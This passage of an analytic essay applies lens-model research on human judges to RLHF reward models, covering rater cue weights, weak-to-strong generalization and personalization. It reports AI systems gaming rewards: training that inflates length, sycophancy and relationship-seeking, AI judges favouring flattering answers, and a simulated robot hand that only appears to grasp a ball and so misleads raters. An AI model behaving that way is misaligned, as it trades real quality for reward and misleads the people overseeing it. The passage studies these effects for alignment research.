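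Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings in two artificial ways. In one, they drew seven random positive weights and used them for every candidate. In the other, they drew new random weights for each candidate, so that there was no policy at all. They repeated each procedure 10,000 times. Their summary for the Brunswik Society gives the results for 231 candidates at a financial company:

| How the seven ratings were combined | Average correlation with job performance |
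|---|---|
| Random weights, the same for every candidate | 0.18 |
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 |

Using the same weights for every candidate doubled the average correlation, although only the signs of the weights reflected any knowledge. These weights were more accurate than the psychologists' overall ratings in 77% of the repetitions. This implies that the psychologists' ratings had a correlation of roughly 0.17, far better than new random weights for each candidate. So the psychologists knew something about which qualities mattered, but their inconsistency cancelled out about as much accuracy as that knowledge added.

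This was the sample most favourable to the psychologists. In the other two, both from a food retailer, their accuracy fell within the range that new random weights for each candidate produced. An important limitation is that the psychologists supplied the seven ratings themselves, so the random weights replaced only the last step, in which the expert combines the ratings into a verdict.

#### Why the weights matter so little

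When cues are correlated, different sets of positive weights produce similar scores. If seven cues all correlate at 0.5 with one another, a sum with weights drawn at random between 0 and 0.5 will typically correlate about 0.98 with an equally weighted sum. If the cues are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two sums is about 0.87. Statisticians use the term *flat maximum* to mean that accuracy changes very little as the weights change near their best values.

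Bishop and Trout list three conditions for it. The outcome has to be so hard to predict that even the best weights do not predict it very accurately. Each cue has to be reasonably predictive, and the cues have to overlap. Predicting success at work or in graduate school meets all three conditions.

Someone also has to choose the cues and know whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Dawes thinks that human expertise lies in these tasks and that people are much worse at combining the cues. One of his examples is a study of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Pathologists coded nine features of each biopsy and then judged the overall severity of the disease. Their overall judgments had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded predicted survival. The weights mattered in this case,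 and the pathologists used the wrong ones, so modeling their overall judgments would not have helped either. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's data, models of those judgments were 0.01 less accurate than the pathologists.

The gain from modeling a judge therefore seems to come mostly from consistency, together with the judge's knowledge of which cues to use and in which direction. The weights captured from the judge often add little accuracy and sometimes reduce it. Further evidence comes from a 1961 experiment by Yntema and Torgerson, described by Armstrong. Six people learned to judge the "worth" of 180 coloured ellipses over 11 days of practice. Worth rose with size, thinness and brownness, but not in a straight line. The judges' final estimates correlated 0.84 with true worth on average, while models of the judges correlated 0.89. Equations using the judges' stated weights also reached 0.89.

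AI answers meet the conditions for the flat maximum less well than job candidates do. Longer answers may be better, worse or neither, depending on the prompt, so it isn't obvious whether length should get a positive or negative weight. And for a factual question, one cue can matter far more than the rest. If quality depends only on correctness, an equally weighted sum of correctness and six other cues, all uncorrelated, has a correlation of 0.38 with quality. A developer therefore can't assume that any sensible weights will do, and it matters whether raters' weights are right.

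### The predicted bail judge

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues ran a much larger test using bail decisions in New York City, where judges decide which defendants go free until trial. They trained an algorithm, the "predicted judge," to predict the judges' decisions from facts in the case file, such as the current charge and the defendant's record. Its training data did not include which defendants later failed to return to court.

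The predicted judge nevertheless ranked defendants by risk better than the real judges did. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that whatever else the judges had responded to, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's own mood, added more error than useful information.

Unlike Goldberg's model, the algorithm in this test was not a weighted sum, which matters for AI. It could reproduce rules such as "a previous missed court date matters more when the charge is minor". A real judge could then do better only because of things outside the file, and on balance these made the decisions worse. But the comparison depends on an assumption about missing data, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Judges may also have had aims other than preventing missed court dates, which would make them look less accurate than they were.

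### How large the gain usually is

In Karelaia and Hogarth's 2007 working paper, models of judges had an average accuracy of 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judges. The models were more accurate on average in every category of task the researchers examined, though by varying amounts.

| Smaller gain | | Larger gain | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.01 | Novices | 0.11 |
| Highly correlated cues | 0.04 | Uncorrelated cues | 0.11 |
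| Judges find the cues themselves | 0.05 | Experimenter supplies the cue values | 0.10 |
| Field studies | 0.06 | Laboratory studies | 0.10 |

These conditions tend to occur together, so Karelaia and Hogarth also entered them into regressions. Expertise and having to find the cues were still associated with smaller gains in both regressions, but correlated cues and field settings were associated with smaller gains in only one. The gain was also smaller where judges were more consistent and where C was higher, as Goldberg's condition requires.

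Rating AI answers is more like the left side of the table than the right, because raters have to find the cues in the text and the cues are correlated. These averages suggest that replacing expert raters with a weighted sum of listed features would bring a gain in accuracy close to zero. The estimates may also be slightly too high, because Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the models' accuracy from published statistics rather than testing the models on new cases, which they warn is the only proper test.

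Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies in which judges received feedback or could learn during the task. The 35 studies they included covered 52 tasks and 1,110 models of individual judges. The models were more accurate than the judges in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13).

| Field | Number of tasks | Average gain from modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 | 0.00 |
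| Business | 10 | 0.02 |
| Education | 6 | 0.11 |
| Psychology | 9 | 0.14 |
| Other, such as sport and weather | 13 | 0.13 |

The differences between fields are less informative than they look. The figure for psychology depends on one study of eight students, which had gains of 0.73 and 0.67 on two of its four tasks. An earlier review by Colin Camerer put the gain for the same study at 0.08. Without the eight-student study, the average for psychology falls to about 0.02, and the average for all fields to 0.06. The figure for education depends heavily on the 98 students who predicted grades. Without them, it would be about 0.05.

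Gains were again larger for novices (0.12) than for experts (0.03). When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error and similar problems, the average gain rose to 0.23 and became slightly larger for experts than for novices. But they took the corrected values from the 2013 meta-analysis, whose method may count some random error twice, so the uncorrected average of 0.07 is the safer estimate.

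Of the 11 comparisons in Armstrong's review, the model was more accurate in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. One of the eight at first appeared to favour the judges. In 1976, Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 companies would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their models 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their own model. Goldberg noticed that some ratios had a few extreme values. After he rescaled those ratios, 72% of the models did better than their officers. Word counts in AI answers are often skewed in the same way, so a model that uses the raw count may do worse than its rater only because the scale is poorly chosen.

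### Errors that survive in the model

Modeling removes only errors that vary around a judge's policy. If the policy itself is wrong, the model applies it to every case. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser pointed out in 1965, in a passage that Goldberg quotes, that modeling several judges together doesn't help if they share a misconception about a cue.

Suppose the quality of an answer depends on accuracy but not on length, the two are uncorrelated, and R_e is 0.80. Every rater weights accuracy and length equally, so G is 0.71. A single rater with an R_s of 0.60 and no other useful knowledge has an achievement of 0.34. A perfect model of the raters reaches 0.57, and so does the average of a thousand of them. The gap between 0.57 and 0.80 remains no matter how many ratings the developer collects.

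Averaging the judgments of 29 of Goldberg's clinicians raised G only from 0.68 to 0.72, so most of the mismatch between their weights and the best weights must have been common to the group. The model of their average judgment had an accuracy of 0.33, compared with 0.46 for the best weighted sum of the same scores.

Shared errors are also easy to mistake for expertise, because the judges agree. In a study from 1917 that Armstrong describes, experts rated 500 ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. They largely agreed with one another, and a model predicted their ratings well. But the model's predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield, because the experts had put too much weight on the length of the ear. Bishop and Trout describe an error that even outsiders shared. Clinicians in the 1960s wrongly believed that paranoid patients drew people with large eyes, and students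 who looked at drawings randomly paired with diagnoses reported seeing much the same false associations.

Applying the judge's weights more consistently lowers accuracy if G is negative, meaning that the weights point the wrong way overall, because the term G R_e (1 - R_s) is then negative too. Armstrong cites experiments showing that academic reviewers are biased against new findings, and says that researchers with such findings should hope the reviewing is unreliable.

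A milder case of this kind may explain the one comparison of his 11 in which the model did worse than the judge. Interviewers for the Israeli military rated more than 26,000 conscripts on several traits and on their overall chance of success. The interviewers' overall ratings correlated 0.230 with the conscripts' disciplinary records, and the ratings predicted by models of the interviewers correlated 0.216. The interviewers had given credit for independence, though there was little reason to expect it to prevent disciplinary trouble, and the models gave that credit every time.

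A model also loses any of the judge's knowledge that its cues leave out. Averaging judges would keep this knowledge if several of them had it, as the composite clinician showed. The loss is hardest to notice when the missing fact is rare but decisive. Armstrong calls such facts "broken leg cues", a term he borrows from Meehl. His example is a formula that predicts horse races from past results, which may still favour a horse with a broken leg even though anyone at the track can see the injury.

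Missing broken-leg cases barely lowers a model's average accuracy. Suppose a model's scores correlate 0.56 with the quality of ordinary answers, but one answer in 100 contains a hidden error, such as a dangerous drug dose, that makes it worse by three standard deviations. If the model misses all of these errors, its scores still correlate about 0.54 with quality across all answers. Armstrong found no study of modeled judges in which broken-leg cases had been a serious problem, but most of those studies compared average accuracy, which would not have revealed one. He suggests letting a person override the model when something important has changed that its cues don't cover.

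## Reward models as models of their raters

In most reward models, a language model turns the prompt and the answer into a long list of numbers, and a final layer computes a weighted sum of them. Hoffman's equations for clinicians were also weighted sums, so most parts of the lens model have a counterpart in a reward model.

| Lens model | Reward model |
|---|---|
| Cues | Numbers the network computes from the text |
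| Captured weights | Weights in the final layer |
| Judgments | Raters' choices between answers |
| Response consistency, R_s | How well the scores predict the choices |
| Test-retest reliability | How often a rater repeats a choice |
| Criterion | Real quality of the answers, usually missing from the data |

The weights in a reward model's final layer are hard to interpret by themselves because they apply to unnamed features. Oprea and Bâra added four named cues (length, refusal, toxicity and relevance to the prompt) to reward models for HH-RLHF, along with terms that let each cue interact with the unnamed features. The AUC rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The named cues had only weak effects individually, so much of the gain presumably came from the interactions. A refusal, for instance, may raise the score after a dangerous request but lower it after a harmless one. To find out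 how much weight an ordinary reward model gives to length, researchers have to do what Hoffman did with clinicians and see how the scores vary with length.

### How a neural network changes Goldberg's comparison

Unlike Goldberg's regressions of individual clinicians, a reward model learns its cues from the text, can combine them in nonlinear ways, and pools the judgments of many raters.

Learned cues and nonlinear rules let the model reproduce more of what a rater does, which increases its advantage over the rater if the additional behavior it captures is useful. For example, if raters mark down code that crashes, a network may learn to recognize such code, whereas a regression on length and layout would miss it. But a network can also learn a rater's preference for answers that agree with his politics, which the regression would have left out.

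With unlimited data, a flexible enough model of one rater would reproduce the rater's average response to every answer and lose only the random deviations. If the deviations have nothing to do with quality, they add variance to the rater's scores without changing the covariance with quality. The model's accuracy is then

r_model = r_a / sqrt(reliability)

The rater from the earlier worked example has an achievement of 0.47. If we assume a test-retest reliability of 0.78, a perfect imitation of this rater has an accuracy of 0.53. This is better than the rater but worse than a plain weighted sum, at 0.56, because the imitation also reproduces consistent habits that have little to do with quality. The flexible model would be more accurate than the weighted sum only if C were above about 0.16. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. On these figures,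 a flexible model would be about as accurate as a weighted sum when modeling an expert, but less accurate when modeling a novice.

Pooling raters' judgments increases the model's advantage over a single rater, because habits that only one person has tend to cancel out. Errors that all the raters share remain. Pooling adds little advantage over the average of a large panel, as with Goldberg's composite judge. But a flexible model may at least match the panel, because it can keep shared knowledge that a weighted sum would lose.

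### Models that outperform their labelers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can be more accurate than the source of its training labels. They trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also separately trained the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. If the small model gets 60% right, and the large model gets 70% when trained on the small model's labels and 80% when trained on correct answers, then training on the small model's labels has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 80%.

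Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every setting, but by very different amounts:

- On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.
- On chess puzzles, where each position has a known best move, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Students only slightly larger than their supervisors sometimes recovered over 40%.
- On the data for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

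The "correct answers" in the ChatGPT data were people's preferences, so only the other two tasks measured accuracy in the ordinary sense.

The students did better than their supervisors because they failed to reproduce some of the supervisors' errors. A student that reproduced every label would have had exactly its supervisor's accuracy. Modeling a person might bring gains by removing random slips, but these supervisors were networks whose labels were repeatable, so there were no random slips to remove.

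*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves a result of this kind for regression. The student's error is smaller than the supervisor's by at least the *misfit*, which is the student's error in predicting the supervisor's labels. The reason is easiest to see when the student is a weighted sum of features and the truth is too. The supervisor's error has two parts: the labels minus the student's predictions, and the student's predictions minus the truth. The first part is a regression residual, so it is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the features, including the second part. The mean squared errors therefore add up:

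supervisor's error = misfit + student's error

If the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is 0.20. The calculation fails if the supervisor's labels contain accurate information that the student's features can't express. The student then loses that information along with the supervisor's errors, a loss that C measures in Goldberg's condition.

Burns and colleagues found that when the student model was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the ChatGPT data often rose early in training and then fell as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would have recovered about five percentage points more of the gap, but finding that moment required the correct labels. They also warn that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small network's errors, because language models are trained on so much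 human writing. If so, a reward model trained on people's choices could gain less than these students did.

Later work has tested students on datasets they weren't trained on. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student reward models with about eight billion parameters on labels from teacher models with one or two billion. They used six preference datasets and two model families. With the simplest training method, the student predicted the original preference labels better than its teacher in nine of 12 tests on the dataset it was trained on, and in 22 of 24 tests on a different dataset. The average gain was 1.2 percentage points on the training dataset and 2.4 on a different one.

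Le and colleagues emphasize how uneven the gains are and how far the students fall short on new datasets. When tested on the dataset they were trained on, the students scored on average 1.0 points below a strong model trained on the original labels. On other datasets, they scored 6.4 points below a strong model trained on those datasets' own labels. The weak teacher accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The rest remained even when the student learned from the original labels, which fits the evidence that raters in different datasets weight cues differently.

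A model can also learn which of its labelers are most reliable. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a strong model learned from several weak ones and adjusted how much weight each received. It usually gave the most weight to the best one, without any information about their accuracy. Goldberg, by contrast, had found no way to pick out his best clinician without the diagnoses. It is unclear whether the weighting method would work with human labelers, since it probably depends on what the strong model has already learned about the task.

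The labelers in all of these experiments were neural networks. For human labelers whose judgments can be checked against an outcome, the best evidence still comes from the studies of clinicians and of the model that predicts bail judges' decisions.

### Agreement with raters and accuracy

Several recent papers compare AI judges with people, and in some the AI agrees with the group better than individual members do. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated 0.70 with the average of four annotators' scores. Each annotator's scores correlated between 0.59 and 0.66 with the average of the other three. An average of four is slightly less noisy than an average of three, but correcting for this would raise the annotators' correlations by only about 3%, so the judge would still be ahead.

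*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agreed more with the majority vote of three human coders than with the individual coders. Agreement was 0.08 higher on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. We would expect this if majority voting removes some of each coder's random errors and personal habits.

In *R^3* (2026), a paper on training robots, individual annotators matched the majority vote on an average of 94.7 out of 100 items, compared with 90 to 93 for three AI judges. The comparison is biased toward the people because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. If three people guessed at random between two options, each would match the majority 75% of the time, while an outside judge would match it 50% of the time.

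None of these results shows that an AI judge is more accurate than a person, because the judges were compared with other people's opinions. In the earlier example of raters who give accuracy and length equal weight, a perfect model of their policy would agree with the majority more closely than most of the raters do, but its correlation with quality would be only 0.57, when 0.80 was possible. To measure accuracy, a developer needs some prompts whose answers can be checked independently, and should report the results for these separately.

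### Reward models that overweight surface cues

A reward model may also give a cue more weight than its raters do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked for this with length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each cue, a language model rewrote answers to contain more of it, for example by changing "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis". It then rewrote the result to remove the cue. Comparing the two rewrites, rather than a rewrite with the original, helps cancel out other changes that rewriting introduces.

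For each cue, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers tested four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset, as well as three general-purpose AI models used as judges.

On average, the models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For the reward models, the rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness but only about 15% for lists, which people liked too. The correlation between having more of a cue and being chosen averaged -0.12 for people and 0.36 for a strong reward model. Random human error explains only part of the conflict. If each person reverses their usual choice 20% of the time, a majority of three will be wrong about 10% of the time, and even a perfect model of their preferences would conflict with the majority that often.

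The models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version higher in 60.1%. Such percentages can exaggerate a difference in weights, because the answer with the higher score always counts as the reward model's choice, however small the gap. If people give lists a weight of 0.3, they will choose the version with a list only 57% of the time, but a reward model with the same weight will score it higher every time.

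This may explain some of the conflict over jargon. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had any. A model that learned this slight preference would favour jargon in every pair where nothing else differed. The people in the test, who had not labelled the training data, compared answers that differed only in jargon and liked it less. The results for vagueness are better evidence that the models differ from their raters. Vagueness correlated with human choices about equally in the training sample and the test, yet the models favoured vague answers far more than people did.

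The two kinds of model differed on sycophancy. The reward models chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did, or slightly less often. The general-purpose AI judges chose them in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing a reward model with an AI judge may therefore make sycophancy worse.

*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* later measured how reward scores correlated with length, tone and sycophancy on another benchmark, and reports a training method that brought the correlations close to zero. But raters may not want a correlation of zero. PRISM participants gave length a clearly positive weight, so a reward model that ignored length would instead give it too little weight.

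Some of a reward model's weights may not come from raters. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer but were built on different language models. One ranked "LOVE" highest, and the other ranked "freedom" highest.

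All ten rankings were positively correlated, but they differed substantially. Models built on the same language model had somewhat more similar rankings, even after Christian and colleagues controlled for performance on a standard benchmark. The models also tended to overvalue common words, and some gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". The researchers suggest that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers in safety data. If so, the models learned to penalize the subject of those answers rather than what led raters to reject them. One-word answers are unlike most of what reward models score in practice, so the size of these effects in ordinary answers is uncertain.

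### Raters with opposite weights

When raters disagree about a cue, a reward model trained on their pooled judgments can misrepresent all of them. Suppose two raters both give accuracy a weight of 1, but one gives headings a weight of 1 and the other -1. The headings weights cancel, so the reward model learns a weight of zero on headings, which matches neither rater.

The disagreement can also lower the reward model's weight on accuracy. If one answer is accurate and has headings while the other has neither, the first rater chooses the accurate one 88% of the time and the second 50%. The average of 69% corresponds to a score difference of 0.80, although both raters give accuracy a weight of 1. The score difference is below 1 because the reward model treats the raters' stable disagreement as noise.

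If 60% of raters like headings and 40% dislike them equally strongly, the pooled weight on headings is about 0.19. An assistant that maximizes the score will use headings for everyone. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, describe a closer split, in which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A developer who can't tell users apart can either always give the majority's answer, which displeases 49% of users every time, or vary the answer, which displeases everyone about half the time.

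Their alternative is to learn the cues from everyone and the weights from each person. The reward for person h is

r_h = w_h1 φ_1 + w_h2 φ_2 + ... + w_hd φ_d

The φs are features that a network computes from the prompt and the answer, and the w_hs are the person's weights on those features. This is Hoffman's equation, except that the cues are learned. The training data record which rater made each choice, so the network can find features on which raters differ. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights, by ordinary logistic regression.

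Barreto and colleagues tested the method on 500 simulated users, who each liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. Given ten comparisons from a new user, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Learning personal weights for the features of an ordinary pooled reward model did no better than the pooled model itself. This suggests that pooling can discard the features people disagree about, and that a developer can't then recover them by adjusting the weights.

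Ten comparisons would probably not be enough for a real person, because the simulated users never made random errors and gave all 13 properties equally strong weight. PRISM participants differed much less from one another, and even a rough estimate of one person's weight on length would take about 65 conversations. In a more realistic test, existing reward models stood in for users, and the personal version usually matched or outperformed the pooled one, though the researchers had first removed the examples on which these models mostly agreed.

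The paper's mathematical results imply that collecting more comparisons from a fixed number of raters can't remove all of the uncertainty about how well the model will serve new people. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound on this uncertainty is lowest when every comparison comes from a different rater. However, estimating an individual's weights requires many comparisons from that person, which leaves fewer for other raters.

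### The PRISM-X experiments

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested each participant's personal weights on that participant. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 participants returned and talked to four versions of a Llama assistant without knowing which was which. One was the standard assistant, and another had further training on everyone's PRISM ratings. A third had the same kind of training plus a short personal code for each participant, which was a weighted combination of components shared by all users. The fourth had no extra training but received a description of the participant in its instructions.

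| Version | Chosen after the first answer | Rating after the conversation, relative to the standard assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard assistant | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal instructions | 17.7% | -3.6 |

Pooled training produced about three-quarters of the gain in ratings. Personalization added only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and its advantage in first choices was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Personal information also barely improved predictions in the reanalysis of the original PRISM data. Changing tastes are probably not the main reason why personalization added so little, since 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied.

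The experiment tested assistants trained with direct preference optimization, which adjusts the assistant on the comparisons without training a separate reward model. The assistants still moved toward cues that people reward. Their first answers were 71 characters longer than those of the versions without extra training. An AI grader also scored them higher for specificity (by 0.46 on a ten-point scale), sycophancy (0.50) and seeking a relationship with the user (0.63).

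With length held constant, each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these associations by the change in each trait suggests that specificity contributed about twice as much to the higher ratings as sycophancy did. So the training amplified specificity, which most people would endorse, along with sycophancy and relationship-seeking, which may harm users in the long run.

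Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant. When it saw the participant's profile and conversations, its rankings had a correlation of 0.99 with the group's overall preferences. But it picked the individual's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. A model can therefore represent the overall preferences of a group of raters accurately while predicting most individuals' preferences poorly.

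### Other ways to model a rater

The lens model treats the rater as a judge who weighs cues. Most work on reinforcement learning from human feedback instead treats the rater as *noisily rational*, meaning the rater knows which answer is better but sometimes makes mistakes.

The formula for a noisily rational rater is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores multiplied by a number β, which measures how reliably the rater chooses the better answer. If β is zero, the rater guesses. A score in this model is the answer's real value to the rater, whereas a score in the lens model is whatever combination of cues predicts the rater's choices, and it may differ from what the rater would want on reflection.

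Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that the noisily rational model, whose formula is a Boltzmann distribution, is too simple. People's feedback depends on their personality and knowledge, on the setting, and on what they learn or how tired they become while giving it. A developer who ignores this will expect errors to cancel out as the data grow, but some will not.

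Raters may also choose sensibly given what they believe, but have mistaken beliefs. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. It sometimes only moved in front of the ball, and people watching the video thought it had succeeded and gave it positive feedback. They were right to value grasping but wrong about what had happened. The paper expresses the difference with two sums over the features a person cares about:

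true value = sum of (actual amount of each feature × its value to the person)

feedback = sum of (believed amount of each feature × its value to the person)

The second sum can explain where a captured weight comes from. Suppose a rater values accuracy at 2 and length at 0, but each standard deviation of length raises the rater's belief in an answer's accuracy by 0.3. A regression will give length a weight of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The lens model describes this weight but can't show whether the rater likes long answers or mistakes them for accurate ones.

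Raters' beliefs about the AI's abilities can also affect their preferences. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, while someone who expects mistakes will prefer the long one, even if both have the same goals. In their study, changing what human raters believed about the AI's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

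Experiments could tell these models apart, because they make different predictions about the same two answers:

| Change | Noisily rational rater | Judge who weighs cues | Rater with mistaken beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An editor pads one answer without adding information | No gain for the padded answer | The padded answer gains if length has a positive weight | The padded answer gains if the rater thinks it contains more |
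| A fact-checker shows that both answers are equally accurate | No change, apart from fewer slips | The preference for length remains | The preference disappears if it came from a belief about accuracy |
| The developer says the AI is less capable than the rater thought | No change | No change | Choices may change |

Each model has some support. People repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones, as the noisily rational model predicts, although this evidence comes from a small sample. Length and layout predict ratings, as the lens model predicts. PRISM participants also rated longer answers as more factual, which suggests that raters give weight to length partly because they believe longer answers are more accurate. The fact-checking experiment would help measure how much of that weight comes from this belief.

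If a developer knew what raters believed about each answer, it could work out what they value, provided their beliefs varied enough. Suppose raters assume that every answer with citations is accurate and every answer without them is inaccurate. Their feedback then shows only the combined value they place on citations and accuracy. Adding answers that raters can check themselves, including some that have citations but are plainly wrong, would separate the two. Lang and Forré prove a general version of this result, but acknowledge that nobody can specify a real person's beliefs exactly. They propose using the internal features of large AI models to approximate those beliefs, but have not yet tested the idea.

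## What happens when an AI is optimized against raters' cue weights

Goldberg's patients filled in their questionnaires before he fitted any equations, and nobody rewarded them for answering differently afterwards. The Oregon applicants and the New York defendants did not adapt to a model either. Cues that predicted the criterion in the cases used to fit a model therefore still predicted it in the cases used to test the model.

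AI training removes this stability because it changes the AI's answers until they score higher. A cue changes most if the reward model gives it a large weight and the AI can easily produce it. An AI can make an answer longer with very little effort, but it may lack the knowledge to make it more accurate.

As the cues change, their validity changes too. Suppose people who know more write longer answers, so that length and substance correlate at 0.6, but quality is substance minus a tenth of length (both in standard deviations). Length then correlates 0.53 with quality, even though padding lowers quality slightly. Now suppose an AI pads its answers by amounts that are unrelated to substance and vary as much as the original lengths did. The correlation between length and quality falls to 0.30. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) warn that a cue in automatic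 scoring that predicts human preferences at first may predict them less well once developers optimize against the score.

### A cheap cue and an expensive one

Suppose a reward model has captured weights of 0.8 on substance and 0.4 on length, while the weights that determine real quality are 1.0 and -0.1. Among the answers that raters judged, the two cues are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Matching is then

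G = (0.8 × 1.0 - 0.4 × 0.1) / (sqrt(0.8^2 + 0.4^2) × sqrt(1.0^2 + 0.1^2)) = 0.85

This is slightly better than the average of 0.81 that Karelaia and Hogarth found for human judges. The reward model seems to perform well on these answers.

Next, an algorithm trains an AI to raise the reward. If x_1 is the change in average substance and x_2 the change in average length, suppose the algorithm maximizes

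0.8 x_1 + 0.4 x_2 - (1/2)(4 x_1^2 + 0.25 x_2^2)

The first two terms are the gain in reward. The last part is the penalty for changing the AI, which is 16 times as large for substance as for length. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that each cue changes by its weight divided by its penalty coefficient.

| Cue | Change | Effect on reward | Effect on quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | +0.2 | +0.16 | +0.20 |
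| Length | +1.6 | +0.64 | -0.16 |
| Total | | +0.80 | +0.04 |

The reward rises by 0.80 and quality by only 0.04. If the true weight on length were -0.15 instead of -0.1, G would still be 0.82, but quality would fall by 0.04. A developer who tested the reward model on fixed answers would hardly notice the difference between these two cases.

High accuracy on fixed cases therefore does not show that a model is safe to optimize against. The effect of a wrong weight on fixed cases is proportional to how much the cue varies among them, but under optimization it is proportional to how easily the AI can change the cue. G falls from 0.85 to 0.08 when we recalculate it by counting each cue in inverse proportion to the effort needed to change it.

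In reinforcement learning from human feedback, much of the cost comes from the penalty that keeps the AI close to its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive what happens under this penalty. When optimization is weak,

change in a cue ≈ β × cov(cue, reward)

Here β is the strength of optimization, and the covariance is taken over the answers the starting model would give to the same prompt. For stronger optimization, the exact formula replaces the reward with its exponential.

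If the cues are independent and normally distributed, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, each cue changes by β times its weight times its variance in the starting model's answers. For a given weight, a cue therefore changes more if the answers already vary widely in it. With β = 1, the penalties of 4 for substance and 0.25 for length describe a starting model whose answers have a variance of 0.25 in substance and 4 in length.

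The same thing happens without training if a developer uses a reward model to pick among answers, as Oprea and Bâra suggest doing with theirs. In the example, picking the highest-scoring of four answers would raise substance by 0.23 and length by 1.84, slightly more than the training did. Oprea and Bâra measured their reward model's AUC on fixed pairs, which can't reveal a shift like this.

### Longer answers

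Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found early evidence in *A Long Way to Go* that training changes cues in this way. They trained small language models against reward models for three datasets and compared the answers before and after training. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Dataset | Length before | Length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
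| WebGPT (questions, rated by people) | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange (technical questions, upvotes) | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations, artificial comparisons) | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The last column is based on how much the reward rose among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. The Stack Exchange answers were already close to the length limit, so the AI had less room to gain reward by making them longer.

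Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after training with the real reward model. The judges may have favoured length. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer. The length-only training must therefore have changed other things too.

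Newer models also produce longer outputs. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that average output length on benchmark questions grows about 2.2-fold a year, or fivefold for reasoning models. Raters' weights are only one possible cause. Reasoning models can solve harder problems by working through more steps, and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that some training algorithms have a length bias built into their loss function, apart from any reward.

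*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measured padding more directly. The study gave 76 models 304 prompts that needed only a few words or a single line of code, such as a question about the largest planet, and counted the characters beyond a minimal answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest score, at 23 extra characters. GPT-5.2 had 87, and all but nine of the models had about 90 or more.

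Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones were slightly wordier, but the correlation of 0.21 (95% interval about -0.05 to 0.45) could be due to chance. Unneeded length is common, but these data don't show that it is getting steadily worse.

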